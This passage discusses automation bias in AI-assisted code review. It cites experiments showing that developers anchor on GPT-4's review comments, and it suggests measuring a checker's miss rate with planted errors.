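A meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found the same tendency across many experiments with alarms. As alarms became more trustworthy, people more often acted on them without looking at the evidence, and they likewise accepted silence more often, with less cross-checking, as it became more trustworthy. In the example with 1,000 steps, about 93% of the flags are false, but 99.9% of the unflagged steps are sound. Reviewers who behave like the people in these experiments will double-check the flags and hardly ever look at the other steps.

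Given those numbers, that isn't necessarily complacent, but it becomes so if the stakes justify reading more or if the checker misses more than its users believe. People can also trust a checker too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people combined a fairly accurate aid's judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

The most direct evidence from programming is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems, either from scratch or starting from a review by GPT-4. The typical review found 50% of the planted problems in both cases. GPT-4's reviews already listed 42% of them on average, so developers who started with one added very little of their own. They kept most of its comments and tended to stay on the lines it mentioned.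 Altogether, their reviews commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch.

Developers didn't save time with GPT-4's help. Their reviews averaged 56 minutes with it and 42 without it, a difference that could be chance, and their confidence was about the same. Developers who had stopped making an effort would probably have finished sooner. It seems more likely that the AI review directed their effort toward reading and verifying its comments instead of searching elsewhere. This limits a reviewer's search much as complacency would, but telling people to try harder wouldn't correct it.

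In a third version, the developers started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it but said that it came from AI. The developers found nearly all of the problems but still didn't save time. A checker that misses very little would therefore be valuable even if people never look beyond it. With only 24 reviews for each version, the experiment could have missed moderate differences, and GPT-4 is much weaker than current models. As checkers improve, reviewers have more reason to trust code that isn't flagged, but they also get less practice at finding the problems that checkers miss. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects practitioners' arguments that automated review erodes reviewers' skill in this way, but these are opinions rather than measurements.

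*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends that people review the code themselves before they see the automated review. This keeps their search independent but loses most of the time the automated review would save, and nobody can review 1,000 steps this way. A reviewer could do it for the riskiest part, for example by writing the test with three refund orders before opening the list of flags.

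Companies could also measure what the checker misses by planting errors, because the checker can process a hundred of them without using any of the reviewers' time. If it caught 80, the company would know its catch rate for that kind of error to within about eight percentage points. Spot checks work less well, because reading 50 random unflagged steps in the example would have only about a 5% chance of finding the remaining error.

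Few companies seem to have such information. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, but this check only shows whether the flags are right. Just 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach users.
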